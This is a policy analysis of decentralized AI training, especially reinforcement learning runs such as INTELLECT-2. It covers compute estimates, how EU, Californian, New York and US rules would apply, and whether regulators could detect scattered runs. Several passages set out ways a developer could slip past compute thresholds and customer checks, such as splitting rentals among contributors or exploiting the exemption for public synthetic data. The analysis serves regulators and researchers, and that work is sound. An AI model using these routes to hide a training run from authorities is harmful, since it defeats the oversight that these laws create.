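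The last column of the table matters for judging how dangerous such a model might be. Small sites have limited memory, so the developer has to train a fairly small model on far more text than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only as good as an efficiently designed one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 used. He notes that this adjustment penalizes moderate overtraining too heavily, because smaller models are cheaper to run and developers often overtrain them on purpose. But this model would be trained on 51 times the efficient amount of text, which is far more than moderate overtraining. Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can match current frontier models therefore looks too strong. The simulation supports the narrower claim that a developer could cross the thresholds, which are based on the number of operations and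 not on how good the model is.

### How far the simulation goes beyond the evidence

The two-year limit comes from a rule about when to stop waiting for better technology. Hardware and algorithms normally improve, and budgets grow, so quickly that a long run would achieve less than a shorter one started later. At current rates, the rule gives a maximum of four and a half months. Rahman gets two years by assuming that an international agreement has already slowed progress.

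He says the set-ups would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins in a six-month run. That can't be true of the cheapest ones, which need nearly the full two years to reach their targets. In six months, the $31 million set-up would reach about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would need at least four times as much hardware to reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, and probably more, because adding copies lowers efficiency.

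Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. By his account, his conclusions extrapolate from these results by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. With more cautious assumptions about splitting models between sites, his estimate of the quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by about half.

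Covenant-72B appeared after Rahman had built the first version of the simulator, so it partly tests his predictions. The run stayed efficient and lost little from compression, matching or beating those predictions. Of the three cost estimates, the $1.6 million one is the most trustworthy, because that run has two copies of a 91-billion-parameter model, close to what people have already done. The $31 million run needs 34 copies and about 20 times the compute of Covenant-72B, which had at most 20 copies. The $3.8 billion run needs more than 2,300 copies, and no published experiment comes near that.

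Training at this scale would also require a lot of text. A model with 180 billion parameters has to process at least 93 trillion tokens to use 10^26 FLOP, about six times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Rahman assumes the developer has enough good text to avoid repeating any, and says that this assumption favors the developer.

### Reinforcement learning's share of training

Rahman leaves out reinforcement learning because it is easier to distribute than pretraining, so anyone who could manage the pretraining could also manage the reinforcement learning. That is reasonable for his question, but a developer who downloads a base model can skip pretraining. Neither study estimates how large or how useful a decentralized run from a downloaded model would be. The answer depends partly on how much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning.

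Companies rarely publish how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all the training that follows. That changed with the reasoning models of late 2024, which learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed to a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level.

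The clearest figures since then come from Cursor, a programming software company that built its Composer models by further training existing base models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives a figure of 85% for Composer 2.5, which starts from an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, but this figure covers all additional training, which for the Composer 2 models also included further pretraining.

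| Model | Later training compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model before late 2024 | 1% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's o1 (2024) | 1% | Illustration by Ord |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 10% | Illustration by Ord |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 100% | xAI's chart, as read by Ord |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | More than 100% | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | About 570%, including further pretraining | Cursor |

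Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip time than of compute, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, if both phases used equal compute, reinforcement learning would take two thirds of the chip time.

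Research on how best to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning's share will keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that small budgets are better used for pretraining and that reinforcement learning should get a growing share as budgets increase. Some of its experiments used models with only 20 million parameters. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

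### What a unit of reinforcement learning buys

The early gains from reasoning methods cost little. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth as much pretraining. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and conventional post-training. Epoch AI calls this ratio a rough estimate from limited data.

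If $2 million of computing can replace $180 million of pretraining, a decentralized run far below any threshold could turn an ordinary open model into a much better one. This is the strongest reason to think that a small decentralized run could matter.

Ord argues that such gains are hard to repeat. In charts that OpenAI published with o1, letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Results for o3 fit this pattern, with its score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

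Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to increase a millionfold to match the jump between generations of GPT, each of which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers have estimated that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten for the same improvement.

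Developers could manage the early increases in reinforcement learning compute because they started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5.

In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) urges caution about the 10,000-fold figure. The charts contain few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. Better algorithms may also have improved the returns. Epoch AI cites experiments in which a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute, though at much smaller scales than o1. If OpenAI's returns doubled in the same way, 100 times as much reinforcement learning would be enough to get from 20% to 80%.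 Ord's estimate therefore relies on a few charts for one company's early models, and it could be wrong for a different training method.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes a separate argument about information. In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. An agent that writes a million tokens and then learns only whether it succeeded gets at most one bit of information. The paper estimates that on such tasks reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. This explains why reinforcement learning takes so much compute, but not why its returns would diminish. A constant gap multiplies the compute needed for every gain by the same factor. Returns diminish only if the gap grows during training, for example because the model moves on to longer tasks.

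### The size of run that would matter

DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Reinforcement learning on a base model of that size with 1% as much compute would take 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Covenant-72B used. Even with 10% as much compute, the run would use less than Covenant-72B did. Matching the pretraining compute, as xAI's chart suggests Grok 4's reinforcement learning did, would take seven times as much compute as Covenant-72B. That gap is much smaller than the 1,000-fold gap in Epoch AI's forecast because the base model's developer has already done the pretraining.

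The largest of these runs would still need about 3,000 H100s for 100 days if the chips ran at 12.5% of their maximum speed, the middle of Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning. If the trainer needed the same share of the hardware as in INTELLECT-2, it would use about 560 of them, slightly more chips than Prime Intellect used for the whole of INTELLECT-3. Contributors would have to provide the other 2,500 or so, about eight times the average pool behind Covenant-72B. This split is only a rough estimate because it is based on a single run with a much smaller model.

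Such a run also would not necessarily produce a large improvement. The gains that take little compute come from first training a base model to reason, and the developers of many open models have already done that. INTELLECT-2 started from one of these models and improved on it very little. A newly released base model without such training would offer more room for improvement. Reinforcement learning for Grok 4 probably took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, if it accounted for half the total training compute. That is roughly 600 times as much as Covenant-72B used, so decentralized runs are nearly as far behind the frontier in reinforcement learning as they are in pretraining.

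No one has published a growth trend for decentralized reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 is the only sizeable example, and estimating a trend requires at least two. A decentralized successor to it would be more informative than another extrapolation from pretraining.

### Who would choose the costlier route

Developers with access to data centers have little reason to use scattered machines. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to keep building efficient data centers and leave internet training to smaller firms that specialize in it. Even Prime Intellect, one of those firms, chose to train INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster. Cursor made considerable progress by starting from an open model, but says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center has the equivalent of a million H100s.

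Renting 3,000 H100s for 100 days would cost about $21 million at $2.90 per chip-hour. A developer who can pay that and has nothing to hide would save little by recruiting thousands of strangers, and would have to check their work and keep them interested for months.

Rahman also says that the extra cost makes distributed training unattractive today, but that developers might accept it if regulation blocked the cheaper route. A company that stood to lose its whole business might pay three times as much, but probably not 38 times as much. People might also contribute hardware for reasons unrelated to cost, such as wanting a model that no company controls. Folding@home and Bitcoin show that people will contribute a great deal of hardware out of idealism or for money, but neither study offers a way to predict how much they would commit to training AI.

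## What the legal texts require of such a run

Pooling strangers' hardware helps a developer avoid regulation only if some rule treats scattered machines differently from a single cluster. The thresholds in the main laws on advanced AI in late 2026 mostly depend on how many operations go into a model, not on where the chips are, so a small reinforcement learning run would stay below them even with all its hardware in one building. Location matters more in two American measures that are not in force, a revoked requirement to report large clusters and a proposal to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities.

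### How much compute INTELLECT-2 used

A generous estimate of INTELLECT-2's compute makes it possible to compare the run with each threshold. Prime Intellect carried out its runs within two weeks, and a step took about 22 minutes, so there was time for about 900 steps. Each step used 4,096 rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues set target lengths of up to 10,000 tokens. If every rollout was that long, the trainer processed

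900 × 4,096 × 10,000 ≈ 37 billion tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. With 32 billion parameters, the trainer's share comes to

6 × 32 billion × 37 billion ≈ 7 × 10^21 FLOP

The workers' share, at 4.5 times as much, is about 3.2 × 10^22. The total is therefore about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

The true figure is probably lower. If the ratio of 4.5 describes hardware capacity rather than operations, and the trainer used nearly every rollout, the total would be closer to 10^22. But the model never learned to keep to its target lengths, and its answers could run to about 32,000 tokens. If they had all reached that limit, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^23.

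Training the base model, QwQ-32B, took far more compute. It comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which the company says it pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting the reinforcement learning Alibaba had already applied. INTELLECT-2 added about 1% to this.

### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering.

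The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to do the counting. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as INTELLECT-2, have until August 2027 to comply.

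A provider has to count toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to train any existing weights it started from. INTELLECT-2's total is therefore about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from Alibaba's pretraining.

The Commission's rule for counting compute used to generate synthetic data fits rollouts well, though its instructions do not mention reinforcement learning by name. When a developer trains on non-public text generated by a model, the compute used to generate it counts, including the compute for text the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. A trainer that discards groups of rollouts with identical scores does much the same thing. Rollout generation therefore almost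 certainly counts towards the 10^25 threshold, no matter who owns the machines.

Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, an exception that could matter for open projects. A pool that published all its rollouts could argue that most of its compute was exempt. The Commission made the exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data, which hardly applies to a developer who generated the text for its own run. But the wording still allows the argument, and a company with a single cluster could make it too. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that every definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to design around it.

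Some of the other work in a decentralized run probably doesn't count. The Commission excludes purely diagnostic computing, and a validator's checks on workers are similar, since they don't improve the model. The Commission also excludes recalculating activations to save memory, which Prime Intellect's trainer did.

Measuring total compute is a little harder in an open pool. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30% and suggests two methods. In the first, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, their running time and the share of that speed they achieved. This is awkward when machines of many types come and go, and impossible if workers don't disclose their hardware. In the second, the provider works from the size of the model and the number of tokens. A pool's operator can count tokens as rollouts arrive, and would miss only those in rollouts that workers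 discarded before uploading.

The Commission also expects providers to estimate their compute before training starts, reasoning that they have to reserve hardware in advance. The operator of an open pool doesn't know how many machines will join, but it can plan the number of steps and rollouts, which determine most of the total compute.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Prime Intellect modified Alibaba's model, and under EU law a large enough change would make Prime Intellect a provider in its own right. The European Commission considers a modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

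INTELLECT-2 used far too little compute to meet this criterion. A third of QwQ-32B's pretraining compute is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 30 times the generous estimate for the run.

A different limit applies if the modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that limit is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. INTELLECT-2's total of 4 × 10^22 is slightly above this limit, but the trainer's share of 7 × 10^21 is well below it, so the outcome would depend on whether rollout generation counts.

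Whether the compute used to generate rollouts counts is less clear for models without systemic risk than for the 10^25 threshold. For these models, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". GRPO can't calculate an update without rollouts and their scores, which is a reason to include generation. But the Commission discusses generated data only in connection with the broader count for the 10^25 threshold, which suggests that the narrower count excludes generation. The case for excluding it seems slightly stronger.

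Prime Intellect could have avoided this question by estimating the training compute of Alibaba's model from its size and the length of its training text. Oddly, a modifier who can't make such an estimate faces the substitute limit, which for this base model is about 35 times lower than the limit for one who can.

The larger problem with the one-third criterion is that a modification can change a model greatly with much less compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mentions institutions that quickly and materially changed open models' capabilities by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original compute. In Epoch AI's estimate for early reasoning training, post-training that used only a tenth as much compute as pretraining brought a very large gain.

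The criterion is only indicative, so the European Commission could still treat a smaller run as a significant change. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes this seem less likely, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third limit. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, whatever its compute.

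Some commercial modifications may already exceed the limit. Cursor says that post-training Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining, which would put it well over the one-third limit if generation counts. Cursor would then have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its additional training data. These duties cover only the modification.

A project that released its weights under a free and open-source license and charged nothing for them would need only the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption does not apply if the model poses a systemic risk.

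The thresholds also leave a gap when one group further trains another's model. Suppose an open base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another group adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold for systemic risk, but the group is not a provider under the one-third criterion, because it added only 22% of the original compute. It is unclear who would have to notify the Commission. If the original developer had done the same training, the extra compute would have counted towards its own model. The gap exists whether the group uses borrowed computers or one cluster.

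### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", meaning broadly trained, general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training, reinforcement learning and other later modifications. The Legislature did not specify whether reinforcement learning includes generating rollouts, but presumably it does, since the training can't be done without them.

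INTELLECT-2's own compute is about 1/2,500 of the legal threshold. Including the base model's compute brings the total to about 1/28 of the threshold.

To be a frontier developer under the law, a person must have trained or started to train a frontier model, and must have used or intend to use at least 10^26 operations on it. On the most natural reading, compute that somebody else used to train the base model doesn't count towards the second condition. A group could therefore start from an open model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations, add 2 × 10^24 of its own, and end up with a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

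A frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model when releasing it. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. Most of the other duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

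The fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers. A small organization whose pool passed 10^26 operations would have to publish information and report incidents, but the state couldn't fine it under this provision for failing to do so.

California's lawmakers deliberately narrowed the law. According to a California Assembly analysis, they removed models below the compute threshold from an earlier version and raised the revenue limit from $100 million. They also wrote into the law that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which might require more legislation. By January 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who the law covers.

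SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate rule for modified models. According to a California Assembly analysis, the rule would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model that was already covered. It would not have applied to INTELLECT-2 either, because it required a covered base model.

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The text published by the New York State Senate uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, including the rule that reinforcement learning counts.

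### How large a run would have to be

A pool that started from a larger open model would come closer to these thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. The following table gives the amount of reinforcement learning on a model of that size at which each rule would apply, assuming that rollout generation counts and that chips run at 12.5% of their top speed:

| Rule | Reinforcement learning compute | H100s needed for 100 days |
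|---|---|---|
| EU duties for a modifier | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,000 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 6.7 × 10^24 | 6,000 |
| Californian and New York duties | 10^26 | More than 90,000 |

The first of these amounts is about 2.3 times what Covenant-72B used, so an ambitious pool might reach it within a few years. The resulting duties would be light, especially for an open project. If the EU's narrower count leaves out generation, the run's total compute would have to be several times larger before these duties applied.

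The American thresholds are higher, at about 200 times Covenant-72B's compute. The EU threshold for systemic risk could rise too. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because they think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

### A cluster defined by its location

President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for models as California's law, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. It also required companies to report large computing clusters, and this part depended on where the machines were. A cluster was reportable if it met all of these conditions:

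- its machines were in a single data center
- links of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them
- it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training

The last condition corresponds to about 50,000 H100s at their top 8-bit speed. If INTELLECT-2 used the equivalent of about 44 H100s, the rough estimate from Echo-2's test, it would have fallen short by a factor of more than 1,000, even with all the chips in one room.

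The first two conditions would have exempted even a much larger run of this kind. INTELLECT-2's workers received the weights at an average of 0.59 gigabits per second, about 1/170 of the limit. A developer could have connected 100,000 H100s at that speed across hundreds of sites without having a reportable cluster. The definition was based on the assumption that serious training needs fast links inside one building, but rollout generation doesn't need them.

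The order's threshold for models would still have applied to such a run, because it had no condition about location. The cluster definition shows how a rule can miss scattered hardware, no matter how much of it there is.

### Customer checks for cloud providers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

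The identity checks relied mainly on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, while the reporting requirement relied mainly on President Biden's 2023 order. The department had not adopted the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and it appears not to have issued a final rule since. The 2021 order could still support the identity checks. In the EU, Erben and colleagues suggest customer checks as one way to find undeclared training runs, but say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives legal authority to require such checks.

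The American proposal defined providers broadly, as Americans who offered processing, storage or other basic computing resources on which customers could run software of their choice. It included free trials and set no minimum size. How it would have applied to a decentralized run depends on where the machines come from.

A marketplace for renting graphics chips would probably have counted as a provider under the rule if it was an American company selling access under its own name. If it only introduced owners to renters, the owners might have been the providers instead. In that case, someone in Ohio who rented out one gaming card would have been legally required to set up a program for identifying foreign customers. Few people would probably have done this, and the government would probably not have checked. The rule would not have covered most owners outside the United States.

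It is harder to say whether the definition covers volunteers, because someone who donates computing time to a project isn't obviously offering a product to a customer. But in INTELLECT-2, the operator's software could send new programs to each contributor's machine and choose the commands that started them, so the operator could run software of its choice on other people's hardware. That is close to what the definition describes. In any case, Prime Intellect is American, so its contributors would have had no foreign customer to identify.

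The proposal would have been weakest against a foreign operator who recruited people to rent machines on its behalf. Suppose the operator needs 44 H100s. If it rents them all from one American provider, the provider learns its name and can see how much computing power it has. If several contributors each rent an eight-chip server and connect it to the pool, the providers see apparently unrelated customers. American contributors don't have to go through the full check, and the check doesn't reveal who is running the pool.

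The operator still needs a trainer. If it rents one from an American provider, it has to identify itself, but only as a customer with one ordinary server. The provider would have little reason to connect that server with the other five. An operator that owns its trainer would avoid the identity check.

### The same run in one building

For INTELLECT-2, nearly every result would have been the same if Prime Intellect had used its own small cluster:

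| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Trigger | INTELLECT-2 | Effect of using one building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | In force | 10^25 FLOP, including the base model | Not triggered, at 3.5 × 10^24 | None |
| EU duties for a modifier | In force | A third of the base model's compute, about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Not triggered, at 4 × 10^22 or less | None |
| The same, if nobody can estimate the base model's compute | In force | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Doubtful, but this limit shouldn't apply | None |
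| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | Not triggered | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Not triggered | None |
| US cluster reports | Revoked | 10^20 operations per second in one data center with fast links | Not triggered | None at this size, but decisive for a very large run |
| US customer checks | Proposed, apparently never adopted | A foreign customer of an American provider | Not triggered by an American operator | For a foreign operator, one provider would see the whole cluster |

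Decentralization can also bring a run under more laws. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated in whole or in part in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If a contributor in Brooklyn generated rollouts for a sufficiently large run, the state could argue that the model was partly developed there. A developer working from a single building in Texas could avoid that argument until it released the model.

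Under EU law, the location of the hardware hardly matters. A provider that uploads a model to a public website from which people in the EU can download it places that model on the market, wherever the provider trained it.

A very large permissionless run might also struggle to meet security requirements. The EU requires providers to protect models with systemic risk throughout development, and California requires large developers to describe how they prevent unauthorized transfers of unreleased weights. INTELLECT-2 sent each new version of its weights to every active worker, including those run by people nobody had vetted. An operator could reply that it had authorized these transfers, or that secrecy was pointless because it planned to publish the weights anyway. The Commission would probably not accept the second argument for a model whose risks the operator had not yet assessed.

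Sending out weights during training doesn't trigger California's duty to publish information about a new model, because Senate Bill No. 53's definition of "deploying" a model excludes giving it to others mainly so that they can help develop it. The duty would apply when the operator released the finished model.

### Who the developer is in an open pool

Compute thresholds only work if someone is responsible for the total. For INTELLECT-2, that would clearly have been Prime Intellect, which chose the base model and the tasks, ran the trainer, and released the result under its own name.

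Under the EU guidelines, the European Commission likewise usually regards the coordinator as the provider when a group or consortium has a model developed by different people or organizations and puts it on the market, though in some cases it might treat the group itself as the provider. People who lent their machines to INTELLECT-2 would have had no provider duties, because they neither directed the training nor released the model.

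The peer-to-peer coordination that Jaghouar and colleagues plan would make the pool harder to shut down, but it wouldn't change who is legally responsible as long as one organization runs the trainer and publishes the model. The run's ledger identifies the pool's owner only by a cryptographic address, so an authority trying to find that organization would need other evidence to connect the address to a person.

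California's definition is harder to apply because it depends on how much computing power a person has "used". An operator that assigns every task and collects the results presumably uses its contributors' machines, but the text doesn't rule out attributing each machine's work to its owner. If a court read it that way, a pool could exceed 10^26 operations without anyone in it being a frontier developer. Decentralization would then exempt a run that the law would cover if one company owned all the hardware.

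The revenue limit would rarely make the operator of such a run a large developer. The operator's total includes its affiliates' revenue, but affiliates are people or companies under common control, so independent contributors' revenue doesn't count. Even if a company with billions in sales lent most of the hardware, its revenue would not make the operator a large developer unless one controlled the other or both had the same owner.

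Covenant-72B had no central trainer, but its developers organized the run and published the model, so they would probably count as its coordinators. RL Swarm also has no central trainer, but each participant could plausibly be the developer of their own tiny model, far below every threshold, while Gensyn supplies the software.

A volunteer project might also fall outside the EU's AI Act, which covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. A group of hobbyists with no company behind it might successfully claim that its work wasn't commercial, but a start-up like Prime Intellect could hardly do so.

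If no one coordinated such a group, the Commission could still try to treat the group as the provider, because the Act's definition includes any "other body" that develops a model. The Commission would then have to find members it could question or fine, and those members might not know how much compute the others had contributed.

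## Policy analyses of what can still be detected and enforced

The thresholds in European, Californian and New York law apply wherever the chips are. But an authority can enforce them only if it knows that a run exists and roughly how large it is, which it currently learns mostly from developers. Policy analysts disagree about how much an authority could find out on its own if a developer spread a run over many sites and reported nothing.

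### Whether scattered training defeats compute thresholds

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, AI policy writer Dean Ball doubts that compute thresholds can last. He first argues that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare them, it misses small models that have become as capable as older large ones. Ball says that 18 months after GPT-4's launch, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks.

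He thinks decentralized training makes this worse because developers could hide the full scale of a run by dividing it among facilities. His main example is customer checks by cloud providers. Lawmakers limit these checks to large customers so that providers don't have to investigate every small one, but a customer who wants to avoid a check then knows how much computing to stay under.

But dividing a training run doesn't reduce the total compute counted under European and Californian law. Ball's argument is therefore strong against rules that apply to each facility or customer separately, but weaker against a threshold for the whole model when the developer is known. He accepts that thresholds are good enough to get the largest AI companies to talk to the government.

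In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about decentralized training are overstated. Decentralizing training may increase the number of data centers, but only about a dozen companies own enough of them to train a frontier model, so a government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already record customers' chip and network use, and could share these records to catch a customer who splits a training run among several providers. A secret network of data centers would also need new fiber-optic cables, and governments could easily spot the construction.

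INTELLECT-2 showed that reinforcement learning does not need the cables, and Transformer itself warns that a shift to reinforcement learning could make training runs harder to monitor.

The argument about ownership depends on the size of the run. Reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4's, about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the estimate given earlier, would take about 280,000 H100s for 100 days. That is nearly as many as the largest data center had in late 2025, so the list of possible developers would be short. A run that matched DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute would need about 3,000 H100s over the same period, or 0.02% of the world's AI chips at the time. Far more than a dozen companies could own or rent that many.

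Ball's better argument about reinforcement learning doesn't involve decentralization. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, were more capable than their size suggested, and he thinks California's vetoed SB 1047 would probably not have covered either. Such a model may fall below a compute threshold even if its developer trains it in one building and reports all the compute used.

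According to Epoch AI, if regulators can enforce rules only through large data centers, the largest model that can escape those rules is the largest one that decentralized projects can train. That limit rises as the projects pool more computers.

### Stopping a run, sharing private data and spreading power

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run into parts that each stay below a reporting limit. They also expect decentralized training to spread advanced capabilities to more people, make runs harder to detect, and make models harder to shut down.

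The last of these risks looks different in reinforcement learning. An authority could have ended the INTELLECT-2 run immediately by switching off its trainer, whereas a true peer-to-peer network could reorganize and continue. But ending the run would not have removed the model, because every active worker already had a recent copy of the weights.

People still need hardware to use those copies. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a powerful open model for many users takes specialized chips, which usually sit in large clusters, so authorities can still intervene there. They warn that the peer-to-peer networks some developers are working on for running models could remove this option too.

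They say the spread of capabilities would matter most if companies stopped publishing their models' weights, because decentralized training would then offer another route to powerful open models. A pool that only does reinforcement learning can't offer this because it needs a base model. If companies stopped publishing new ones, the pool would have to keep using old ones or join a pretraining project.

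Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralized training. People and companies hold far more data than they publish. Decentralized training could let a model learn from unpublished conversations, car sensor readings and security camera footage without the owners handing over the data or the data leaving the country. Cheap, collectively owned models could also reduce the economic and political power of a few companies.

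Neither benefit has shown up clearly in reinforcement learning so far. INTELLECT-2's workers sent the full text of every rollout to the trainer, including any private information it contained, and RL Swarm's participants publish their answers. INTELLECT-2 got nearly all its ability from Alibaba, which limits how much independence from large companies its contributors gained.

While INTELLECT-2 was still training, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raised the possibility in *Import AI 409* of "loose federations of organizations" that pool their computers around the world to train models. He made his prediction conditional on such models being good and producing economic value.

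INTELLECT-2 did not meet that condition. Prime Intellect's own tests showed only small gains, and Kryś and colleagues cite independent results in which the model seemed to do worse than its base model. They say it is unclear whether decentralized training caused this. Clark's forecast about size was more accurate. He expected a decentralized run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Epoch AI reported that month that a 72-billion-parameter run was under way, though it was pretraining, not reinforcement learning.

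A federation of organizations would also be easier to oversee than an anonymous crowd, because organizations have addresses and legal representatives. Jurisdiction might be the harder problem. Clark counted 18 contributors to INTELLECT-2 across America, Australia and northern Europe, so no single government could have questioned them all.

### What satellites and power meters can see

Size, power use and heat make a large data center hard to conceal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate how hard it would be for governments to find clusters of different sizes. They work at MIRI, as Rahman does. The power figures below assume 10 kilowatts for every eight H100s:

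| H100s in one place | Power | Can a government find them? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 MW | Yes, they are hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 12.5 MW | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.25 MW | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 | Less than 125 kW | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 20 kW | Likely to be a challenge |

Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as 16 average households. That would be unusual for a house but normal for a workshop or a small office building.

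INTELLECT-2's hardware, roughly estimated at 44 H100s, would have been difficult to find even in one room. The 3,000-chip run would draw nearly 4 megawatts in a single building, and an intelligence service might well notice it. The same chips would not stand out if they were spread over several hundred sites. The trainer's share, about 560 chips, would draw about 700 kilowatts in one place, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a site of that size could be detected.

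*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement to more reliable methods, because they don't show what the chips are doing.

### Why rollouts look like ordinary use

An inspector who could see everything that happens on an inference worker would see it load a language model and generate answers to questions. A chatbot server does the same kind of calculation. An answer becomes a rollout when a trainer uses it to update a model, which may happen later and in another country. A company could even collect ordinary answers to its customers and decide months later to train on them.

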